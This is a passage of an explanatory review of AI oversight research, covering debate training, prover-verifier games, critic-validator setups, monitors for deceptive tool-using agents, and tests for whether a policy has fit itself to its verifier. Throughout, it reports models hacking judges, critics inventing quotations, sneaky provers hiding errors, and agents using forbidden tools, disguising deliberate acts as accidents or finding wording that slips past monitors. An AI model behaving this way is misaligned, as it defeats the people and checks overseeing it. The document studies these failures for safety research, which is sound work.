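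The concurrent experiment also used different tasks, an older set of school competition problems that its starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already mostly solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why its designers limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems hard again. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to solve problems within the limit that it could already solve without one. The result still shows that a solver can improve while the judge gets worse, so a falling MCC is a warning sign but does not prove that the answers are getting worse.

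### A weaker judge, and a solver told to be wrong

Kenton and colleagues switched off their judge's reasoning and limited its reply to under 50 words to approximate a judge that can't solve the problems itself. They also tried a longer debate in which the solver replies to the critique before the judge decides.

The weakened judge held up worst on its own, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a reply, and accuracy followed the same pattern. With the reply, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the reply had not helped the normal judge, perhaps because its verdicts were already holding up.

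In front of the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, and the solver's first answers were better. The two sides' bluffs may partly cancel out, but the experiment does not show that they would still do so with stronger debaters.

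The researchers then instructed the solver to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it complied, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. It stopped complying as training went on, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the ordinary prompt. This was probably because a correct solution is easier to defend than a wrong one, so ignoring the instruction earned more reward.

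This also happened with the judge alone, so it is mostly an effect of the reward rather than the opponent. The opponent again made the gains last longer. When the weakened judge also faced a critic instructed to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as before.

The researchers call an instruction in a prompt a mild test because the model has no established habit of answering wrongly. Ingrained behaviour may be harder to remove. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slow the training that removes a model's ingrained underperformance.

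### Does the critic have to learn as well?

Training a critic alongside the solver takes a lot of compute and produces the judge hacking described above. A fixed critic would avoid much of this, but it would also weaken the case for debate as a contest, since the benefit would come from a second opinion rather than from an opponent that adapts.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than the judge alone, or even worse. They conclude that training the solver and critic together is essential. They argue more generally that a strong enough optimiser will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. A fixed judge with a fixed critic is still a fixed source of reward, so the solver should eventually learn what gets past both.

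The evidence for that conclusion is thin because the paper gives no figures for these runs. In the main experiment, the solver and critic share parameters, so practice at finding mistakes in solutions could directly improve the model's own solutions. Replacing the critic with an outside model removes both this practice and the adapting opponent. Training a separate model as the critic would separate the two effects, but it would double the memory needed.

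The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different answer, using selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate how often a solver would give a correct answer if it picked the best-scoring of n random solutions, and how that rate changed if the critic picked the most damaging of m critiques.

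The calculation requires no further sampling. If there are N solutions and a particular one is i-th from the bottom in the judge's ranking, the chance that it comes out best in n random draws is

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above a given solution, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic's formula is the same, but with the ranking reversed.

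On programming problems, selecting answers more strongly for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic that wrote one critique per draw reversed this effect and also reduced judge hacking on formal proofs. Letting the critic choose the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference. On visual puzzles there was little judge hacking, and selecting for the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

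Letting the solver reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the formal proofs. Because longer debates use more computation, the researchers also compared debate with giving the solver an equal amount of extra thinking. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking was more useful on the proofs.

Arcadia Alignment regards the question as open, although this result seems at first to contradict Google DeepMind's conclusion. The main experiment covered 28 questions, and the results become less certain as selection concentrates on fewer critiques. The effect also varied between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where finding an input that broke the program was just within the model's ability. On another problem, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample,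 and selecting for damaging critiques made the results worse.

The fixed critic in this experiment also had an advantage it would lack in ordinary training. Its score for each solution was an average over many critiques, which removes much of the noise in the judge's opinion. A follow-up comment on the post separated the effect of averaging over critiques, which helped a lot, from that of searching for the most damaging one, which helped little except on programming problems with a reply. In Google DeepMind's training, the judge gave eight verdicts but read only one critique of each solution. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit of debate by averaging over several critiques from a fixed critic, though neither group tried this in training.

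More importantly, selection never changes the solver. All 50 solutions come from the same model, so the solver cannot learn over thousands of problems what a particular critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation because training may favour a trick that works on every question, as impersonating the judge did. A fixed critic could then be nearly as good as an adapting one early in training but much worse later. This explanation is consistent with both results, though neither tests it.

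Another of Google DeepMind's experiments suggests why a better critic might add little even in training. The researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. It could often tell whether a solution was correct, but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

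### How far one critique goes without training

A second opinion can help a judge even when neither model is optimised. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges from the same developer and measured how accurately the judges labelled the stronger models' answers. The critic was free to agree with the answer. Their later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems.

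The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones. This penalises a judge that accepts every answer. If 60.8% of answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table shows the judge's scores with four kinds of material. In "full debate", both sides also reply to each other.

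| Task | Stronger model and judge | Answer alone | Answer and self-defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
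| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

When debate helps, a single critique provides nearly all of the benefit. On the puzzles and programming problems where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw the replies. Google DeepMind also found that a reply added nothing for the normal judge.

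Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with self-defence, in which the stronger model argues for its own answer unopposed. On mathematics, every judge did worse with self-defence than with the answer alone, so debate looks good partly because it is compared with a poor alternative. A developer who currently shows a judge only the answer would see a clear gain from debate in only four of the eight rows.

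Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In reviewed samples of correct verdicts on programming problems, the smaller gpt-oss judge had checked the work itself 82% of the time after self-defence but only 31% after a debate. Because that first set had only five pairings, the two conditions are a plausible hypothesis. Both also tend to hold for the more capable pairs, so their effect is hard to separate from that of general ability.

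The later results cast doubt on how much checking even the better judges do. On programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that difference is because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the opinion of a better-informed critic.

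A judge that mostly copies the critic would be fine for labelling a fixed set of answers, but it could be a problem in training because the solver would be rewarded for fooling the critic. The risk is greater if the solver and critic are the same model, as at Google DeepMind, because they tend to miss the same flaws. An adversarial reward might help by making the critic look harder for flaws, or it might lead the critic to object constantly instead of giving an informative opinion.

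The experiment cannot show which, because its critic was not rewarded for winning. One reader of the post objected that it was not adversarial debate, only a grader with extra scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial and said they plan to train models on both kinds. Their results therefore concern the value of a critique at the moment of judging, and leave open whether an opponent has to adapt once a solver starts learning to get past it.

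A more direct test would train copies of one solver against three kinds of critic: a fixed one, a separate one that keeps learning, and one that shares the solver's parameters. The judge and the number of critiques per answer would be the same for all three. If the fixed critic kept up at first and then fell behind, that would support the argument for an adapting opponent. If only the version with shared parameters did well, practice at criticism would be the better explanation.

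### After the opponent has gone

Google DeepMind plans to use the solver without the critic. Its accuracy figures suit that plan in one respect, because they are based on the answer the solver gives before the critic responds.

But the solver's standard prompt still tells it to expect an adversarial review, in which an opponent named Bob will look for any error, however subtle. The prompt also says that the judge may be less capable than the solver and will rely entirely on the explanation. If the trained model saw this warning before every problem, it could have learned to be careful only when the warning appears.

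The solver in the judge-only runs probably received the same announcement. The paper's appendix contains only one standard solver prompt, the judge's instructions in those runs mention an absent Bob who wins if the solver is wrong, and the published solution to the letter problem refers to Bob repeatedly. So the announcement alone probably does not explain why debate did better. It also did not prevent reward hacking when no critic appeared, which suggests that a warning has little effect unless the reward reinforces it.

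None of this measures how much the solver relies on having an opponent. Kenton and colleagues don't report testing the trained solver without the announcement, or continuing training after removing the critic. The first test would need only a different prompt and the same problems. If accuracy stayed near 74.7%, the solver's habits would not depend on being told to expect a review. If it dropped substantially, the published figure would overstate the model's accuracy in ordinary use, although the researchers would have to rule out the possibility that any unfamiliar prompt lowers accuracy.

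Training could also continue after the critic is removed, with the same judge still giving rewards. Those conditions produced hacking in every judge-only run, so the experiment would measure how quickly the solver learned to hack compared with a model that had never debated. If debate training had left the solver with robust habits, hacking should take longer to appear. If it hacked just as fast, the critic would have protected the reward without changing what the solver was inclined to learn, and developers would need to keep the critic for as long as they kept training.

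Kenton and colleagues mention a partial alternative to removing the critic: training the models by debate, then occasionally running a full debate once the system is in use to catch bad behaviour. They warn that this could fail if the models were already misaligned enough to collude. The solver would also still have some reason to expect an opponent, so the success of occasional debates would not show how it behaves when it is sure it has none.

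## Training the verifier alongside the system

Google DeepMind trained its critic throughout each run but kept the judge frozen, so both players could exploit any weakness in the judge until the end. A developer can instead keep training the verifier on the answers that fooled it, so that the policy no longer faces a fixed set of errors. Adversarially trained reward models use the same idea. But a verifier that learns from one policy's answers may learn to recognise that policy's habits instead of correct work. The policy and verifier could then adapt to each other, instead of only the policy adapting to the verifier.

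### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In a prover-verifier game, a prover writes a solution and a verifier, often a much smaller model, estimates whether it is correct. The verifier learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, including some written to fool it, and the prover learns from the verifier's scores. The labels require a known answer to every training problem. For the game to help with work that people cannot check, what the prover and verifier learn must therefore carry over to that work.

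*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, applies the game to school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. A single model plays two provers, and the prompt sets its role. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it.

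In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. Its training data mix solutions from the original prover with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct. The verifier then stays fixed while the provers learn to convince it. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the new solutions are added to the next verifier's training data.

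Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average leaves 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A solution with an above-average score earns its adjusted score if it is correct and loses that amount if it is wrong. A solution with a below-average score gets −1 either way. So if the second solution is wrong, it still gets a higher reward (−0.5) than a correct third solution (−1). Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness first because training went worse with a reward that put correctness first.

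Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to catch up, and the flaws in its solutions became harder to see. An early solution to a problem about lemonade sales rambles about the seller's motives. A later one, about painting rooms, divides 1,150 square feet by the 400 that a gallon covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons to buy from three to four, and every later step is correct.

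Kirchner and colleagues also gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end they did about as well as on the untrained model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. When a prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. The sneaky prover's solutions may also have grown harder for people to judge, but the evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain why they did worse.

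Training the prover to write clear solutions made it less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of OpenAI's trained prover at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding this loss by having one model find the answer and a second write it up for the verifier.

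### A translator for the solver's answers

Kim and Lee built that version in February 2026. They trained a solver based on Llama 2 7B only to produce correct answers, then froze it. A translator built on the same base model rewrites each of the solver's solutions for a smaller verifier, Qwen2 1.5B. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator is also given the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.

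The solver is often wrong. In the paper's theory, the faithful translator tries to make even a wrong answer convincing, and at equilibrium the verifier rejects the result. In training, however, when the solver is wrong, a translation with an above-average score loses reward in proportion to that score. This discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing, but it requires known answers.

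On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so the tax had disappeared. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the tax.

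They did not test the translations on people, and their published example is not encouraging. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states the 42, calculates 126 for today, and answers 168 without ever adding the two. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. Anyone checking only whether the answer follows from the steps would find the wrong answer more natural. This is one example, but it suggests that the translator learned to write short solutions that this verifier accepts, even if a person cannot check them.

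### What a restart can reset

Kim and Lee train the translators and the verifier afresh from their base models in every round, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their players. Only stored solutions pass from one round to the next.

A restart discards whatever the models' parameters have accumulated. If the translator and verifier trained continuously for eight rounds, they could develop a private convention. The translator might start to end its correct proofs with a certain phrase, the verifier might learn to treat the phrase as a sign of correctness, and each round would strengthen the habit. After a restart, the new translator starts from ordinary prose and would have to discover the phrase again. A restart could also free the verifier from a narrow rule that it picked up early and that training never corrected.

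The stored solutions can bring some of this back, because a new verifier can learn the old convention from them. Kirchner and colleagues found a similar problem. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier can do well by recognising which prover wrote a solution. They trained a very small model to tell the two provers apart. It did so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last, which is reassuring. Under the reward that put correctness first, however, the provers stayed easy to tell apart, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool.

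A restart also doesn't help within a round, when the translator trains against one frozen verifier and can learn its errors, as any other policy could. Every verifier starts from the same base model, so they may all start with the same blind spots.

Kim and Lee don't test what the restart contributes. They report that the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first. This suggests that the verifier had become more robust, but the same could have happened without a restart. A proper test would run the game with and without restarts, then pair each translator with verifiers from the other runs.

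### Holding up against any prover

A verifier that rarely errs against the prover it trained with can fail completely against a different one. Suppose 95% of a prover's planted bugs are loops that run one time too many and 5% are unit errors. A verifier that catches all the loop bugs but none of the unit errors has a false-positive rate (the share of buggy programs it accepts) of 5%. Against a new prover that plants only unit errors, its false-positive rate is 100%.

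*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses the stricter standard from complexity theory, which requires a proof system to have both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it faces the intended prover. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever prover it faces, including provers that no training run has produced. The two error allowances, ε_c and ε_s, must add up to less than 1.

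Ordinary training minimises average error, which can hide a failure of soundness. A verifier that always misjudges the same 1% of programs has an average error of 1% but a worst-case error of 100%, and a dishonest prover can keep submitting those programs. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define a game in which both players' losses depend on the verifier's worst cases. They prove that a valid proof system corresponds to an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, assuming that the prover will find the best reply.

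The theorem describes where training should end up, but real training isn't guaranteed to get there. In their larger experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o as the prover, which argued about Python programs, and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the two best protocols improved on a verifier trained alone by around 11%. To measure worst cases, the researchers ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols also beat the lone verifier on this measure. But all ten runs used the prover that the verifier had trained with, so the measure captures failures on difficult programs but not failures against unfamiliar provers.

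Kirchner and colleagues came closer to testing soundness. They trained new sneaky provers, which shared no parameters with a helpful one, against verifiers from each of five rounds, using three reward rules. Later verifiers took longer to break. When the verifier was one hundredth of the prover's size, no attack on verifiers from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained breakable until the fifth round.

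The verifiers resisted provers they had not encountered in training, which is good evidence against the narrowest kind of co-adaptation. However, the attackers came from the same model family and had a limited budget. In a variant where the prover was trained only to convince the verifier, the verifier generally became more resistant to that kind of attack, but only sometimes to the other two.

### Going round in circles

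Two players can also improve against each other in every round without either getting better overall. Suppose a sneaky prover can hide three kinds of flaw, and the verifier has time for only one check. The table gives invented figures for the chance that each check catches each flaw.

| Check | Wrong sum | Misquoted figure | Missing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the sums | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Reread the question | 0% | 100% | 50% |
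| Try more cases | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Each flaw gets past one check, is caught by another and breaks even against the third. If the verifier redoes the sums, the prover learns to leave out a case. When the verifier learns to try more cases, the prover misquotes a figure instead. When the verifier starts rereading the question, the prover goes back to wrong sums, and the verifier goes back to redoing them. Each newly trained verifier catches its current opponent, so a developer who looked only at the latest pair would see the verifier succeed every time.

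If the verifier chose its check at random, it would catch each flaw half the time, and the prover would gain nothing by switching flaws. This is the equilibrium, but training that always responds to the latest opponent does not converge to it.

Keeping old provers' solutions in the data helps only if they have enough weight. In Kim and Lee's data, each round has twice the weight of the one before. If the last three rounds featured a wrong sum, a missing case and a misquoted figure, their shares are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Rereading the question then catches 71% of the flaws, redoing the sums 43% and trying more cases 36%, so the verifier still picks the check that suits the latest flaw, and the cycle continues. With equal weights, each check would catch half of the flaws. A verifier able to learn all three checks could escape the cycle, provided that its data kept including examples of each flaw.

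In a pure cycle, each verifier would be as easy to break as the last. The number of steps needed to break the verifier rose in OpenAI's main runs, which counts against a pure cycle. Under the reward that put correctness first, the number fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again from round 5. That could be a cycle, although Kirchner and colleagues suspect the cause is that the two provers' styles were easy to recognise. Google DeepMind saw no clear cycling between its solver and its co-trained critic.

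### A critic that has to be right

Google DeepMind's critic could earn reward by persuading the judge to reject a correct solution. *RLAC* (2025) prevents this with an external validator. A generator writes a text or a program, a critic names one probable error in it, and the validator checks only that point. If the validator confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are swapped.

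The reasoning is that a text meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would always find that requirement, so a single check could replace hundreds. In one experiment, Qwen3 8B wrote eight-sentence biographies and the validator looked up facts on Wikipedia. After training with the critic, 88.9% of the stated facts were correct, compared with 86.7% after training that checked every fact. Training with the critic took 76,800 checks, while checking every fact took 438,949.

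To test whether the critic had to keep learning, the researchers also trained a smaller generator, Qwen3 4B, against a frozen critic. In another run, they let the critic keep learning but replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Learning critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
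| Frozen critic, real verdicts | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Learning critic, real verdicts | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The outside check made the largest difference. With random verdicts, the generator ended slightly worse than it began, even with the critic still in place. The case for training the critic is less clear, because the generator's share of correct facts was higher with a frozen critic. *RLAC* attributes this to the generator stating less. That is a fair objection if readers want informative biographies, but someone who cares mostly about avoiding errors might prefer the frozen critic.

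The benefit of training the critic shows more clearly in the critics' own accuracy. Late in training, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the learning critic. The frozen critic's challenges were therefore justified about 19% of the time. Roughly 17.5% of the facts in its generator's test biographies were wrong, so if the training biographies were similar, the critic did little better than picking facts at random. The generator had learned to avoid the errors that this critic could spot.

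The results in programming were similar but smaller. The share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator's final score on the HumanEval benchmark was 93.3% with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

The validator itself stays fixed, and a generator could learn its errors too. The biography results would not show this, because the same fact-checking method supplied both the training verdicts and the final scores.

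### A monitor whose accusations need evidence

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to agents that use tools. The ordinary reward depends only on the agent's final output, so the agent can gain by doing something forbidden along the way. A monitor therefore reads the full record of the agent's actions. It either reports that nothing is wrong or makes an accusation, in which it identifies the suspect behaviour, cites evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the accusation.

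A fixed verifier then judges the accusation. A simple program first checks that the quoted behaviour and evidence appear in the record, and then a language model assesses whether the evidence supports the explanation. The monitor gains reward for claims the verifier confirms and loses reward for those it rejects. A confirmed accusation also reduces the agent's reward. The monitor learns faster than the agent, so the agent always faces something close to the best available monitor.

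The paper also derives how accurate the verifier has to be. Suppose a perfect verifier gives c points for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report that nothing is wrong, and −c for anything else. The right claim scores at least c more than any wrong one. If the real verifier's scores are off by at most ε, this margin is still at least c − 2ε, so an ideal monitor reports truthfully as long as ε is below c/2. If the penalty also outweighs what the agent could gain by cheating, the agent stays honest too.

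Li and colleagues started from agents that had already learned to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning. In a role-playing task, the agent could hide its own mistakes or motives from a user. In a search task, it could look up the answers through a forbidden channel, and in a shopping task it could use two restricted tools. The table compares a fixed monitor with one that learns.

| Agent | Deception in role-play (fixed / trained monitor) | Forbidden look-ups in search | Shopping success without cheating |
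|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.4% / 6.3% | 48.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 67.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.4% / 9.4% | 97.3% / 0.0% | 14.1% / 79.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.6% / 7.2% | 24.8% / 0.0% | 80.5% / 85.9% |

The role-play figures vary a lot between samples. A fixed monitor did nearly as well as a trained one in the shopping task with Qwen3 8B, but the trained monitor did much better elsewhere. With another kind of fixed monitor, which gave only a verdict, deception fell at first and then rose sharply as the agent found wording that got past the monitor. Some agents admitted a deliberate act but presented it as an accident.

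The outside check mattered as much as the monitor's training. When Li and colleagues removed this check, a program that looks for the quotations, the verifier approved 50.6% of unfounded accusations, and the agent used the forbidden channel 99.9% of the time. The monitor still caught 97.5% of the cheating, so the agent probably cheated because honesty no longer gave it an advantage.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose cheating always earns 1, honest work earns 0.5 on average, a confirmed accusation subtracts 1, and the monitor accuses the agent every time. If the verifier confirms 97.5% of accusations against cheating and 50.6% of those against honest work, cheating earns 1 − 0.975 = 0.025 on average and honest work earns 0.5 − 0.506 = −0.006, so cheating is slightly better. With the full verifier and Qwen3 8B, the rates are 91.1% and 1.9%, so cheating earns about 0.09 and honest work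 about 0.48.

The opposite mistake did equal harm. Without written reasoning, the verifier rejected 87% of valid accusations, and the agent again cheated almost every time.

The measured error rates do not establish that the theorem applies, because they are averages and the theorem limits the largest error on any possible case. This difference matters because training tends to find the cases where a verifier is worst. The complete designs all had average error rates below 25%, though one reached 24.3%. At 25%, the average deviation would be c/2, since an unfounded accusation that gets through moves the score from −c to c.

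Li and colleagues also had a 3-billion-parameter monitor oversee the 8-billion-parameter agent, and the results were about as good. They present this as weak models overseeing strong ones, but the smaller model only had to find the evidence. The verifier that ruled on the accusations was Qwen3 8B, the same size as the agent. This arrangement could still be useful, since checking a quotation and a short argument is easier than reading the whole record, but the experiment doesn't show how weak the verifier can be.

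### Judges that meet newer models

A verifier's accuracy can drop on unfamiliar answers even when nobody has trained a system against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judges on answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer ones. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. In each test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

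Singh and colleagues trained each of the three judges with three methods, and all nine combinations did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training a judge on newer answers instead improved its accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. For one of the methods, they also continued training the judges from older answers on newer ones. Two of the three ended within a point of judges trained from scratch on the newer answers. So continuing to train an existing verifier need not do harm in itself, at least when the answers come from models that are not trained to fool it.

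None of the answering models had learned from these judges' scores, so the losses come from a change in the kind of answer, not from co-adaptation. Judging by these losses, if a co-trained verifier did five points worse with a new prover than with its own partner, the new prover's unfamiliar answers could account for the whole difference. New questions also lowered the judges' accuracy, by up to 10.2 points compared with questions from their training. To attribute a drop to co-adaptation, a developer would have to keep the questions the same and compare the drop with that of a similar verifier that had never trained with either prover.

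## How to detect dependence

Every form of dependence is hard to test for because a difference between two scores can have several causes. For instance, Singh and colleagues' judges lost accuracy on newer models' answers, although nobody had trained those models to fool the judges. A test therefore needs a control, an extra measurement that would come out differently if something other than dependence had caused the difference.

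| Form | Test | What it needs | Sign of dependence | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the verifier | Compare the training score with ground truth | Some answers with reliable labels | The gap grows during training | A stand-in for the truth that shares the verifier's errors |
| Co-adaptation | Cross-play | Partners from other runs, including a neutral one | Partners do better together than their other results predict | Runs that all learned the same habits |
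| Reliance on opposition | Remove or swap the overseer | Control over what the model believes about who is checking | Accuracy falls | A model that still suspects a check |

### Comparing the training score with the truth

To test whether a policy has fit itself to the verifier, a developer saves copies of the policy during training and gives each copy the same questions. The training verifier and someone who knows the correct answers both score the responses. Each copy has to write new responses, because a fixed set of old ones can't contain tricks that the policy learned later. An audit of the verifier before training, like the one in the access-control experiment, has the same limitation.

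The number of labels needed depends on the size of the gap. With 100 labelled answers, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is enough to reveal a large gap. Detecting a three-point change between two stages takes about 2,000 labels per stage.

If nobody can label the answers, a developer can compare the training verifier's score with a held-out verifier's, but this may miss most of the gap between the training score and true accuracy. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time. Its training verifier accepts every correct answer and 90% of the wrong ones, so the training score is 96%. A held-out verifier accepts every correct answer and 75% of the wrong ones, so its score is 90%. The two scores differ by 6 points, but the training score is 36 points above true accuracy. In general, when both verifiers accept every correct answer, the comparison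 reveals only 1 − g/f of the true gap, where f and g are the shares of wrong answers accepted by the training and held-out verifiers. In this example, that is one sixth.

For the same reason, agreement between the two verifiers adds little evidence that an answer is correct. Of the answers that the training verifier accepts, 37.5% are wrong. If the two verifiers tend to miss the same errors, 33% of the answers that both accept are still wrong.

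A useful held-out check therefore has to work differently from the training verifier. Zhou, for example, made the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The developer also has to keep the check out of training decisions. Choosing the best of 20 saved policies by their held-out scores favours any policy that happens to fool the held-out verifier, even though that verifier was never used to give rewards.

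### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

Two verifiers can be equally accurate even if a policy could fool one much more easily than the other. Suppose each rejects 90 of 100 flawed solutions, but when asked what is wrong, the first names the actual error in 80 cases and the second in only 30. The second verifier's other 60 rejections are presumably based on something else, such as hesitant wording. A policy that learned to write confidently could then get the second verifier to accept up to 70 flawed solutions instead of 10, without correcting any of them.

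Telling these verifiers apart requires solutions whose errors are already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) provides such solutions for questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with a small set on law. Some of the errors are mistakes that models made unprompted. Others were written by experts, or by models that were told to insert an error and whose output experts then reviewed.

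Recchia and colleagues asked models to classify each solution as correct or flawed and to identify any error. A Claude model then compared each explanation with the expert's. The table gives the best results on each task, which may come from different models. For the F1 score, correct solutions are the positive class.

| Material | F1 for correct or flawed | Share of flawed items whose error the model named | Comparison for naming the error |
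|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4%, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69.1% | 78.5%, o3 with a correct solution to consult |
| Theorem-based mathematics | 0.872 | 87.4% | 90.5%, o3 with a correct solution to consult |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6%, human experts |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | – | 40.1% | 26.4%, human experts |

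The science score of 0.799 is weaker than it looks, since half of those solutions are correct and a verifier that approved everything would score 0.667. On the same questions, GPT-4o judged whether solutions were correct about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did but was worse at naming the errors, so a ranking based only on verdicts would not have shown the difference.

The last row matters most for debate. A critic can lead a judge to the right verdict with a bad objection, and neither the models nor the human experts were good at noticing this. The judge's accuracy would look fine while training rewarded the critic for the wrong skill. Recchia and colleagues also note that when debate works less well on harder questions, marked errors can help explain why. The judge may be struggling to follow honest debaters, or the debaters may have found that specious arguments succeed.

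Low scores call for some caution, because two experts can describe the same fault differently. Even when given a correct solution, o3 agreed with the author about the first error in only 78.5% of the science cases. Planted flaws may also differ from the flaws that a policy learns under pressure from a verifier, so a verifier that passes this test can still have errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Several of the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, already matched or beat the experts, so the datasets are more useful for testing weak judges than strong ones.

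### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

Ordinary training can miss a weakness because a policy learns only the exploits it happens to try. A stress test searches for weaknesses deliberately. A 2025 experiment used a simplified Codenames, a party game about word associations. A model based on Llama 2 7B saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a clue. A fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed.

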